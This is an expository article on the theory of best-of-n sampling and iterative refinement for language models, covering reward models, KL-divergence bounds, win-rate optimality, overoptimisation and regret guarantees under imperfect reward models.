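# Theoretical explanations of best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement in language models

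## What are these methods, and what would count as explaining them?

Best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement are ways to get better answers from a language model by using more computation when it answers, without retraining it. In best-of-n sampling, the model answers the same prompt n times, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the answer to return. In iterative refinement, the model writes one answer, then rewrites it in response to comments, which are often its own.

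At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts as a simple way to test how quality changes as selection for a given measure of it becomes stronger. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made best-of-n the working method of a system that answers questions using a web browser. Their largest model drew 64 answers to each question. Refinement at first usually required a separate model and training data for each kind of task. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, showed that a general-purpose model could do it with suitable prompts alone.

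People often prefer the answers these methods produce. It is harder to explain why they do and when they stop, and even stating the question precisely requires a few definitions.

### Answers, scores and distances

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and giving it the same prompt twice will usually produce two different answers. The base model, which papers often call the reference policy, is the model a method draws its answers from.

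The reward model gives an answer a single number, its score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the answer a person preferred. Nakano and colleagues used about 16,000 such comparisons for training and kept 5,500 for evaluation. What connects scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

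P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out a stronger assumption, that all raters share one set of preferences, when in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values. A single scale also cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) notes that most inference-time methods still assume the formula holds.

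Theoretical work adds one more quantity, the true reward, which is the quality that the score is meant to estimate and that the algorithm never observes. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the true reward is a convenient fiction at best, because if people only supply comparisons, it is unclear that any meaningful number exists behind the ranking.

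Both methods change which answers come out, and researchers measure the size of that change with the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and a base model p,

KL(q, p) = sum over all answers y of q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a base model can write only two emails, a blunt one and a polite one, each with probability 1/2, and a reward model scores the polite one higher. (This example adapts one from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).) If we draw two emails and keep the one with the higher score, we get the blunt email only when both draws are blunt. That happens with probability 1/4, so the polite email has probability 3/4. The divergence is then 3/4 × ln(1.5) + 1/4 × ln(0.5), or about 0.13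 nats. With more draws it approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the value for a method that always returns the polite email. Researchers care about the divergence because a small value suggests that the method has kept the base model's other abilities intact.

### The two procedures

Suppose the prompt asks for an email requesting data from a colleague. Best-of-n sampling with n = 4 works as follows.

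1. Give the prompt to the base model four times, independently, and collect four emails.
2. Give each email, together with the prompt, to the reward model and note the score: say −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3.
3. Return the email with the score of 1.3 and discard the others. If two emails tie for first place, pick one of them at random.

The winning answer leads the runner-up by 0.4 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer it only about 60% of the time.

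Madaan and colleagues introduce refinement with almost the same example. A person writes "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude, and softens it. In their procedure, one language model performs every step, using three different instructions.

1. Give the model the prompt and collect a first email.
2. Give the model the prompt and the email, and ask for feedback. The instruction contains examples of good feedback, which point to a particular phrase and propose a concrete change, such as replacing "ASAP" with a polite request.
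3. If the feedback finds nothing left to fix, or the rounds have run out, stop and return the latest email.
4. Otherwise give the model the prompt, all the emails so far and all the feedback, ask for a new version, and go back to step 2.

The experiments in *Self-Refine* allowed at most four rounds. Other versions of refinement get the feedback from a reward model, a person or a program that runs code. Refinement differs from best-of-n in that each new email depends on the earlier ones (sequential sampling), while best-of-n draws its emails independently (parallel sampling). The basic refinement procedure also returns the last email, which may not be the best.

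### What is automatic and what is not

Some of what these methods do needs no explanation. The highest of five scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first four, so adding a draw never lowers the winning score. The winning score would still rise with n if a random number generator replaced the reward model. Judged by those random scores, the best of 64 answers would beat one fresh draw 64 times in 65, or about 98% of the time, because each of the 65 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Human raters would prefer the selected answer only half the time. A winning score that rises with n is therefore no evidence that the answers have improved.

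Refinement lacks even this guarantee, because a new email replaces the old one whatever its quality. Storing every answer and returning the highest-scoring one at the end restores the guarantee. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this.

An explanation of the gain from best-of-n sampling has to account for the spread in quality among the base model's answers as well as the quality of the scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection returns 0.90, and a random pick averages about 0.74. If the scores tie, selection is a random pick and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the four answers are equally good, however accurate the reward model is.

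A higher reward-model score does not necessarily mean that people will prefer an answer. When Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-64 answers with single answers from the same base model, human raters preferred the selected answers 68% of the time. The selected answers would have the higher reward-model score about 98% of the time, provided ties are rare. Some of this gap comes from disagreement among raters. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed only 73% of the time. With raters like these, even a perfect selector would fall short of 98%, so the 68% figure alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to errors in the reward model.

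Revising an answer helps in some conditions but not others, so explaining iterative refinement means identifying those conditions. With GPT-4 in *Self-Refine*, refined dialogue replies scored 74.6% on preference, against 25.4% for unrefined ones, but the share of correct answers on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, found that most models gained little from five turns of revising on their own but a good deal from revising with guided feedback.

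Finally, neither procedure has a built-in way to detect when it starts making answers worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to optimise a reward model more and more strongly. Human preference for the summaries rose and then fell while the predicted preference stayed high, a pattern known as overoptimisation. In refinement, a new round can improve one aspect of an answer and worsen another, as Madaan and colleagues saw when their models created acronyms.

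### Three measures of preference

Claims that people prefer an answer are based on three quite different measurements: the reward-model score, the win rate according to an AI judge, and the win rate according to human raters. A win rate is the probability that a method's answer beats a comparison answer, counting a tie as half a win.

The score is the easiest to obtain, but best-of-n selects for it, so it cannot serve as an independent check. It can also be biased relative to human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the improvement made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Selecting by that score will favour long summaries more than people would.

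An AI judge is a language model that receives written criteria and grades answers or picks the better of two. How closely its judgments match people's depends on the task. Madaan and colleagues reported that GPT-4's preferences had an 82% correlation with human ones for rewriting the sentiment of a review, but 68% for acronyms. In a study with 288 participants, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that its judge agreed with the human majority on the quality of arguments 72.0% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reported more encouraging results. On 1,994 items, the average agreement between two people, corrected for chance, was 0.801 (1 is perfect), and several AI judges came close to that figure or slightly exceeded it.

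High average agreement can hide a consistent bias, and best-of-n would select answers that the bias favors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists known biases, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for the judge's own writing, and warns that a judge can be very consistent without agreeing with people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge's criteria shift with the pair of answers being compared. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 15 of 21 AI judges preferred answer A, while four of seven people preferred answer B. Both groups agreed that A was warmer and B more direct, so they seem to have weighed those qualities differently. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the case shows how judges can read an answer as people do and still choose differently. Adding judges may not help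 much. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a vote among eight judges recovered human labels about as well as the best single judge.

A judge's scores can also correlate with reference scores overall and still be poor for selecting answers. Landesberg tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but it captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because the judge and the reference agreed on which prompts tended to get poor answers. Best-of-n can only choose among answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation was 0.27 and about two-thirds of pairs tied. The reference scores came with the dataset, so the 21% measures agreement with those scores rather than with new human judgments.

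Human raters are the imperfect standard for the other two measures. Their verdicts depend on their instructions, which is why Nakano and colleagues hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions when comparing WebGPT with popular answers from Reddit. They also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so a human win rate does not measure truth.

The choice of measure also affects theoretical results. According to Sriraman and Block, an earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues judged best-of-n by its expected true reward and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead judge it by win rate, measure the reward model's error by the comparisons it gets wrong, and prove that best-of-n is optimal when n is chosen well. The two results don't contradict each other because they use different measures.

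### What an explanation must supply

Madaan and colleagues motivate refinement by comparing it to the way people redraft their own writing. The comparison makes the method easy to understand but does not explain the results. People also check and redo their mathematics, and we could not have predicted from the comparison that refinement would barely help there. A proper explanation has to meet four requirements.

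First, an explanation needs assumptions that someone can check. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) observes that existing theory assumes a reward model of some stated accuracy without addressing whether a finite set of human comparisons could produce one. Such a theorem explains a real system only once someone has measured the reward model's accuracy. Assumptions can also go unstated. Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is accurate only if the base model rarely gives the same answer twice.

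Second, an explanation must derive the observed effect from its assumptions step by step. Saying that refinement works because models can improve their answers only restates the observation.

Third, it must specify when the methods fail. Both sometimes make answers worse, so an account on which they always help is false. A useful explanation would identify the values of n, the prompts or the kinds of feedback for which they stop helping.

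Fourth, it must predict results that nobody used in building it. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and found that it predicted human preference for best-of-n answers well, though it was less dependable for models trained directly against a reward model. But a prediction can be accurate without giving a reason, and this one does not explain why people prefer the selected answers.

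*Self-Refine* comes closer to an explanation when it discusses why refinement brought little or no improvement on mathematics problems. It traces this to the feedback step, because the models could not tell whether their solutions contained an error. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that accuracy should improve once something else identifies the wrong answers. When an outside source did so, accuracy rose by more than 5 points. The explanation still lacks a derivation of how large the gain should be for feedback of a given reliability.

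## How much does best-of-n raise the score, and how far does it move from the base model?

We can derive the size of best-of-n sampling's effect if we measure it by the reward model's score and leave aside whether people agree with that score. A short argument gives the win rate and the distance from the base model for any prompt and any reward model. The average gain in points also depends on how the base model's scores are spread. Until the last part of this section, "win rate" means the win rate according to the reward model.

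### Replacing each score with its rank

Best-of-n only compares scores, so its choice stays the same if we replace the scores with other numbers in the same order. We can replace each score with the answer's rank u under the base model, which is the probability that a fresh answer from the base model scores no higher. An answer with rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the base model writes. If no two answers ever tie, the rank of a fresh answer is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and Beirami and colleagues use this to derive the distribution of best-of-n.

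The highest of n uniform draws is below some value t only if all n draws are below t, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating gives a density of n × t^(n−1). The new probability q(y) of an answer y is therefore its base probability p(y) multiplied by a weight that depends only on its rank:

q(y) = p(y) × n × u^(n−1)

With n = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely as under the base model. An answer in the middle, with rank 0.5, becomes half as likely, and one with rank 0.1 becomes 1/250 as likely. No answer can become more than n times as likely.

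A fresh answer has probability u of scoring below an answer with rank u, so the selected answer's win rate is its average rank. This average is the integral of t × n × t^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1).

For the KL divergence, we average the logarithm of the weight, ln n + (n−1) × ln u, over the selected answers. The average of ln u under the density n × t^(n−1) is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

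| n | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 |

The win rate is close to its upper limit by n = 16, while the divergence keeps growing with the logarithm of n. The values in the table don't depend on the prompt, the base model or the reward model.

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues used this KL formula, and at least five later papers treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far smaller.

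The formula fails because a language model has a finite list of possible answers, at least when their length is limited. Each answer then occupies a whole interval of ranks, as wide as the answer's probability. Best-of-n returns an answer when the highest of the n uniform draws lands anywhere in its interval. If F is the probability that a fresh answer scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, then

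q(y) = F^n − G^n

The usual formula measures how far the distribution of ranks has moved. Each answer corresponds to an interval of ranks, so going from ranks to answers discards the position within the interval. Discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so the formula is an upper bound on how far the distribution of answers has moved. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this inequality to extend the bound to reward models that give different answers the same score. The formula is exact if every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

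The error can be large in the previous section's example, where the base model writes a blunt email or a polite one, each with probability 1/2. With n = 4, best-of-n returns the blunt email only if all four draws are blunt, which has probability 1/16. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84, but the true value has almost reached its limit of 0.69. The win rate is also lower than n/(n+1). At n = 4 it is 0.72 instead of 0.80, and it never exceeds 0.75, because a polite email ties with half of the base model's answers.

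The size of this error depends on how often the base model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 16 and answers no likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but short factual ones do not. When they gave Gemma 9B prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20.

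They also propose an estimator for practical use. It needs only n and ε, the probability that the base model gives to the answer best-of-n returned:

estimate = (1−ε)^n × [ln n + (n−1) × ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] × ln( [1 − (1−ε)^n] / ε )

(1−ε)^n is the probability that n fresh draws all miss this answer. When ε is tiny, that probability is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. When n is large compared with 1/ε, the draws are very unlikely to all miss, and the estimate approaches ln(1/ε), the true divergence for a method that always returns this answer. For the two emails at n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, much closer to the true 0.46 than the usual formula's 0.64.

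The estimate varies from run to run, so it has to be averaged. The variation is large when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate never falls below the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but nobody has proved it. Their proven results do show that papers that plotted quality against the formula were unfair to best-of-n, because they overstated how far it had moved from the base model.

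### How many points the score gains

To work out how many points better the selected answer is, we need the shape of the base model's score distribution on the prompt, not just the answers' ranks. If the scores follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 16 is 1.77 above, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above. The gain per extra answer shrinks quickly. Going from 4 to 16 draws adds about 0.74 standard deviations with 12 extra answers, and adding another 0.74 takes 84 more.

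Experimenters had noticed that the score gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for best-of-n and for models retrained to raise the score. Mroueh explains this with a bound that applies to any method. It starts from a standard inequality in information theory. For any new distribution q, base model p and positive number λ,

λ × (average score gain) ≤ KL(q, p) + ln( average under p of e^(λ × (score − mean score)) )

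Mroueh then assumes that the base model's scores are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. In symbols, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where σ plays the role of the standard deviation. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

average score gain ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

For best-of-n, we can insert the KL formula because an upper bound is enough. The table compares the result with the exact gains for three shapes of score distribution, with all values in standard deviations.

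| n | Square-root bound | Gaussian scores | Uniform scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 4.19 |

At n = 4, the shape of the score distribution hardly affects the gain. By n = 100, exponential scores, which have a long upper tail, gain more than twice as much as uniform ones, although the win rate is 0.99 in every case. The exponential gain also exceeds the bound, which doesn't apply because exponential scores are not sub-Gaussian. For heavier tails like this, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence itself.

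The bound therefore depends heavily on the assumption, which has to be checked for each reward model. Mroueh points out that we cannot justify it by saying that scores have a fixed maximum, because the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number. Where the assumption holds, no algorithm can beat the bound at the same divergence. Exceeding it requires a base model whose scores have a heavier upper tail.

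### The best possible trade-off

To judge whether best-of-n makes good use of the distance it moves, we need to know what the best method would achieve. Suppose we want the distribution q that maximises

average score under q − τ × KL(q, p)

where τ, the temperature, is the price in points of each nat of divergence. The solution is the KL-regularised optimum:

q*(y) = p(y) × e^(score of y / τ) / Z

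Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any q, the objective equals τ × ln Z − τ × KL(q, q*). The first term is constant and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = q*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the same family of distributions gives the highest average score for any fixed limit on the divergence.

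Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to retrain a model with a reward model, optimizes toward this same optimum. Nobody can sample from the optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write. Best-of-n needs only n draws and their scores, so it would be a practical substitute if its output distribution were close to the optimum.

The optimum weights each answer's probability by exp(score/τ), and best-of-n weights it by u^(n−1), where u is the answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for one-step answers with distinct scores, the two distributions coincide only if the score equals a constant plus τ × (n−1) × ln u. Such scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. Gaussian scores have no maximum, so the two distributions differ.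 The optimum then shifts the whole bell curve upwards and exactly reaches Mroueh's square-root bound, while best-of-4 raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations, about 91% of the 1.13 that the bound allows.

The shortfall can be larger. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. A single draw scores 0.09 on average. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.24 and moves 0.42 nats from the base model. The highest possible average at that divergence is about 0.32, so best-of-4 achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain. It falls short because it uses only the ranking of the answers and ignores that the rare answer scores five times as high as the next one.

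### Near-optimality for win rate

The results differ if the aim is a high win rate instead of a high average score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) argues that win rate is the more natural aim when the data consist only of comparisons, because comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much.

The proof reuses the argument above. Since the win rate is the average rank, maximising it for a given divergence is the same problem with the rank u in place of the score. The best distribution is therefore proportional to p(y) × e^(c × u), where the constant c depends on how much divergence we allow. This exponential weight is very similar to the best-of-n weight, n × u^(n−1). At the divergence of best-of-4, the highest possible win rate is 80.4%, and best-of-4 reaches 80.0%. The shortfall is largest at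 n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point, and is about 0.01 of a point at n = 16.

In the three-answer example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 72.3%, and to one decimal place no method with the same divergence can do better. However, it falls a third short by another measure on the same answers.

Gui and colleagues assume that scores are continuous, so ties never occur. They consider this a mild assumption because a language model has so many possible answers. That is reasonable for long answers but doubtful for the short factual ones, where the KL formula can be inaccurate.

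A method that is near-optimal for a given divergence can still need more draws than another method with the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of the base model's answers reach it, the win rate is 1 − w/2, the divergence is ln(1/w), and the procedure needs 1/w draws on average. Setting w = 0.4 matches the 80% win rate of best-of-4 with an average of 2.5 draws instead of four, but the divergence is 0.92 nats instead of 0.64. A developer who mainly wants to reduce computation might reasonably choose rewind-and-repeat if a suitable threshold is known in advance.

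### Getting closer to the optimum for average score

Yang and colleagues found a setting in which best-of-n also approaches the KL-regularised optimum for average score. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The number of samples grows with the answer's length m as n = e^(δm), where δ is the divergence allowed per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, tends to zero.

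The proof has two steps. First, when n is this large, the mix of tokens in the selected answer converges to the mix the optimal distribution would produce, so the average scores per token become equal. Second, any distribution that stays within the same divergence limit and scores almost as well as the optimum must be close to it.

The theorem concerns only the divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two distributions may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The number of samples also becomes impractical for longer answers. At 0.05 nats per token, best-of-n needs about 150 samples for an answer of 100 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 200. The theorem also assumes that tokens are drawn independently, which is not true of real language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove this assumption and prove the same limit for models in which each token depends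 on a fixed number of earlier ones. They still need the score to be a sum of local scores, which suits a penalty for repeated words better than a reward model that judges a whole answer.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations without these limits. With random base models and random scores over more than 1,000 possible answers, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The simulations suggest the two methods are often closer than the theorem guarantees, although random scores may not resemble those of a trained reward model.

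Another approach is to change the selection rule. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduces a version that draws n answers as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/τ). The four emails in the previous section had scores of −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3. Soft best-of-n returns the top email 45% of the time at τ = 1 and 82% of the time at τ = 0.25. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as τ approaches zero, and a single draw from the base model as τ grows.

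The rule works because the sum of the n weights, divided by n, is an estimate of Z, the quantity that nobody can compute exactly. More draws make the estimate better, so for a fixed τ the method converges to the KL-regularised optimum. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the optimum from soft best-of-n satisfies

KL(q*, soft best-of-n) ≤ (1/n) × sinh²( 1/(2τ) )

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. No better rate than 1/n is possible in general. With n = 16 and τ = 1, the bound is 0.017 nats, so the match is close. With τ = 0.1 it is over 300 nats, which guarantees nothing useful. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit of small τ, exactly where the guarantee disappears. In the three-answer example, it stays visibly below the optimal curve until n reaches about 50, while soft best-of-n can follow the curve if τ is not too small.

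### What optimality against KL leaves open

All these results assume that the reward model's scores are correct, although the human raters in the WebGPT experiment often disagreed with them. Mroueh extends the square-root bound to the true reward by adding a term for the reward model's largest error, but this is still an upper bound and does not guarantee any gain. Results on regret under an imperfect reward model, such as Sriraman and Block's, need further assumptions about the model's errors. At large n, the true reward can fall while every quantity in this section continues to rise.

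Win rate also doesn't measure the size of a win, so a method that makes most answers slightly better and a few much worse can have a high win rate. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong target when scores have a meaningful scale.

Finally, the KL divergence is only a proxy for how much a method changes behaviour that the reward model was not meant to change. Two models can be equally far from the base model and behave very differently. Gui and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, to imitate best-of-8 on dialogue and summarisation, and compared it with models trained by two standard methods that learn directly from preference pairs. At similar win rates, judged by a reward model, the standard methods nearly doubled the average length of the answers, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes.

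## When does a higher score mean a better answer?

Best-of-n raises the score, but users care about the true reward, which the algorithm never observes. Any guarantee about the true reward needs an assumption about how far the scores can be from it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on the average squared error of the scores and finds that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block, who found best-of-n optimal, instead assume a limit on the share of comparisons in which the scores are wrong.

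### The sample-and-evaluate framework

Huang and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and treat the base model and the reward model as black boxes. An algorithm can draw answers from the base model and obtain each answer's score and its probability under the base model. They measure the algorithm's computation by the number of answers it draws. Best-of-n fits this sample-and-evaluate framework, although it does not use the probabilities. The formulas below assume that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

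The reward model's error, ε², is the average of (score − true reward)² over answers from the base model. If ε = 0.01, scores are typically off by about a hundredth of the scale. The average weights each answer by how often the base model writes it, so a badly wrong score on a rare answer can barely change ε.

The framework compares an algorithm with a better model, called the comparator. The comparator can be hypothetical, such as the base model restricted to its best answers. Regret is the comparator's average true reward minus the algorithm's.

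The coverage coefficient C measures how hard it is to find the comparator's answers by sampling from the base model. If the comparator gives answer y the probability g(y), and the base model gives it p(y), then

C = sum over all answers y of g(y)² / p(y)

A comparator that draws only from the better half of the base model's answers makes each of those answers twice as likely as the base model does, so C = 2. If it draws only from the best 1%, C = 100. A higher C means worse coverage.

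### A limit for every algorithm

Huang and colleagues prove that some regret is unavoidable, however many answers an algorithm draws. For any algorithm, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε² and a comparator for which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the base model's answers fall into 16 equally common groups, and the reward model gives all of them the same score. The score is right in 15 groups, but in the remaining group the true reward is 4ε higher. The average squared error is then (1/16) × 16ε², which is ε². A comparator that draws only from the better group has C = 16 and gains 4ε, which equals √C × ε. The algorithm has no way to identify the better group, so that group could be the one it returns least often, at most 1/16 of the time. Its regret is then at least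 15/16 of 4ε. More draws don't help, because no draw reveals the true reward.

### The bound for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

as long as n is at least a constant times C × ln(1/ε). We can call the part that falls with n the search term and the part that grows with n the error term.

The search term covers the risk that none of the n answers is as good as the comparator's. To derive it, imagine someone who knows the comparator's probabilities and accepts each drawn answer with a probability proportional to g(y)/p(y), treating any ratio above a cap M as M. The cap loses at most C/M of the comparator's probability, and the chance of accepting nothing is roughly e^(−n/M). Setting M = n/ln(1/ε) reduces that chance to about ε and limits the loss from the cap to C × ln(1/ε)/n. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring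 of the same n answers, so its answer scores at least as high as the one this person accepts.

The error term accounts for the risk that the highest score is wrong. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as under the base model (see the previous section). If every wrongly scored answer becomes n times as likely, the average squared error among selected answers is n × ε², so the average error is at most √n × ε.

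For example, suppose 99% of the base model's answers have both a true reward and a score of 0.50, and 1% have a true reward of 0.41 but a score of 0.51. Then ε = 0.01. A single draw returns a bad answer 1% of the time. Best-of-100 returns a bad answer whenever at least one of its draws is bad, which happens 63% of the time. The average loss rises from 0.0009 to 0.057.

The table shows the bound for C = 2 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

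| n | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The sum is lowest when n is about 150, where it equals 0.18. The general limit, √(C × ε²), is about 0.014. The theorem behind that limit does not cover coefficients below 16, but the grouping argument still works with two groups and gives a regret of at least 0.007.

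These numbers are upper bounds on regret. A value of 0.95 at n = 10 is consistent with a very large regret, but the actual regret may be tiny. With a less accurate reward model, the bound soon becomes uninformative as n grows. At ε = 0.1, the error term reaches 1, the whole range of the true reward, by n = 100.

With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithm, while the general limit is proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error to an eighth would therefore reduce the limit to an eighth, but the best-of-n bound only to about a quarter. A better proof could not remove this gap, because Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is a case with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. The best n also depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know and which can vary between prompts.

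### When best-of-n nearly reaches the limit

Best-of-n has a much better guarantee if the comparator does not make any single answer far more likely than the base model does. The uniform coverage coefficient, C∞, is the largest value of g(y)/p(y) over all answers. When n is at least C∞, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

regret ≤ e^(−n/C∞) + √(n × ε²)

The search term now shrinks exponentially, so a small n is enough. When n is about C∞ × ln(1/ε), the bound is √(C∞ × ε² × ln(1/ε)), which has the same form as the general limit except for the logarithm. The comparator that draws from the better half of the answers has C = C∞ = 2, and its bound at n = 10 is about 0.04 instead of 0.95.

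The two coefficients can also be far apart. If the comparator raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the others almost unchanged, C is only about 2, but C∞ is 1,000. The average coefficient stays small because the comparator rarely gives that answer.

If answers are either right or wrong, the natural comparator gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. C and C∞ then both equal one divided by the base model's accuracy. Tuned best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for tasks like mathematics problems graded on the final answer. For open-ended tasks with many degrees of quality, Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be much larger than C.

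### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n, a larger n finds better answers but also increases the effect of wrong scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two effects with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second parameter, β. It aims for the distribution q that maximises

average score under q − β × ½ × (C of q − 1)

where "C of q" is the coverage coefficient with q in the place of the comparator. The penalty is half the chi-squared divergence in its usual definition, another measure of distance between distributions. It is useful here because the average error of the scores under q is at most √(C of q × ε²). Limiting the coefficient therefore limits the damage that wrong scores can do.

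The best distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by max(0, (score − λ)/β), where the cut-off λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm samples approximately from this distribution. The four emails from the first section can illustrate the steps, although their scores (−0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3) do not all lie between 0 and 1.

1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
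2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers is 1. With β = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.6 and the emails have weights of 0, 0, 1.2 and 2.8.
3. Work out the largest weight that any answer could have. If no score can exceed 1.5, this is (1.5 − 0.6)/0.25 = 3.6.
4. Draw up to n new answers and go through them in order. Accept each one with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first accepted answer. The email scoring 0.9 has a 33% chance of acceptance, and the one scoring 1.3 has a 78% chance.
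5. If no answer is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

If the base model wrote only these four emails, equally often, the accepted email would be the top one 70% of the time and the runner-up 30%. A higher β spreads the choice over more answers. The name refers to a principle from reinforcement learning, pessimism in the face of uncertainty, which means distrusting high estimates that are based on little evidence.

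Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee is, up to a constant,

regret ≤ √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

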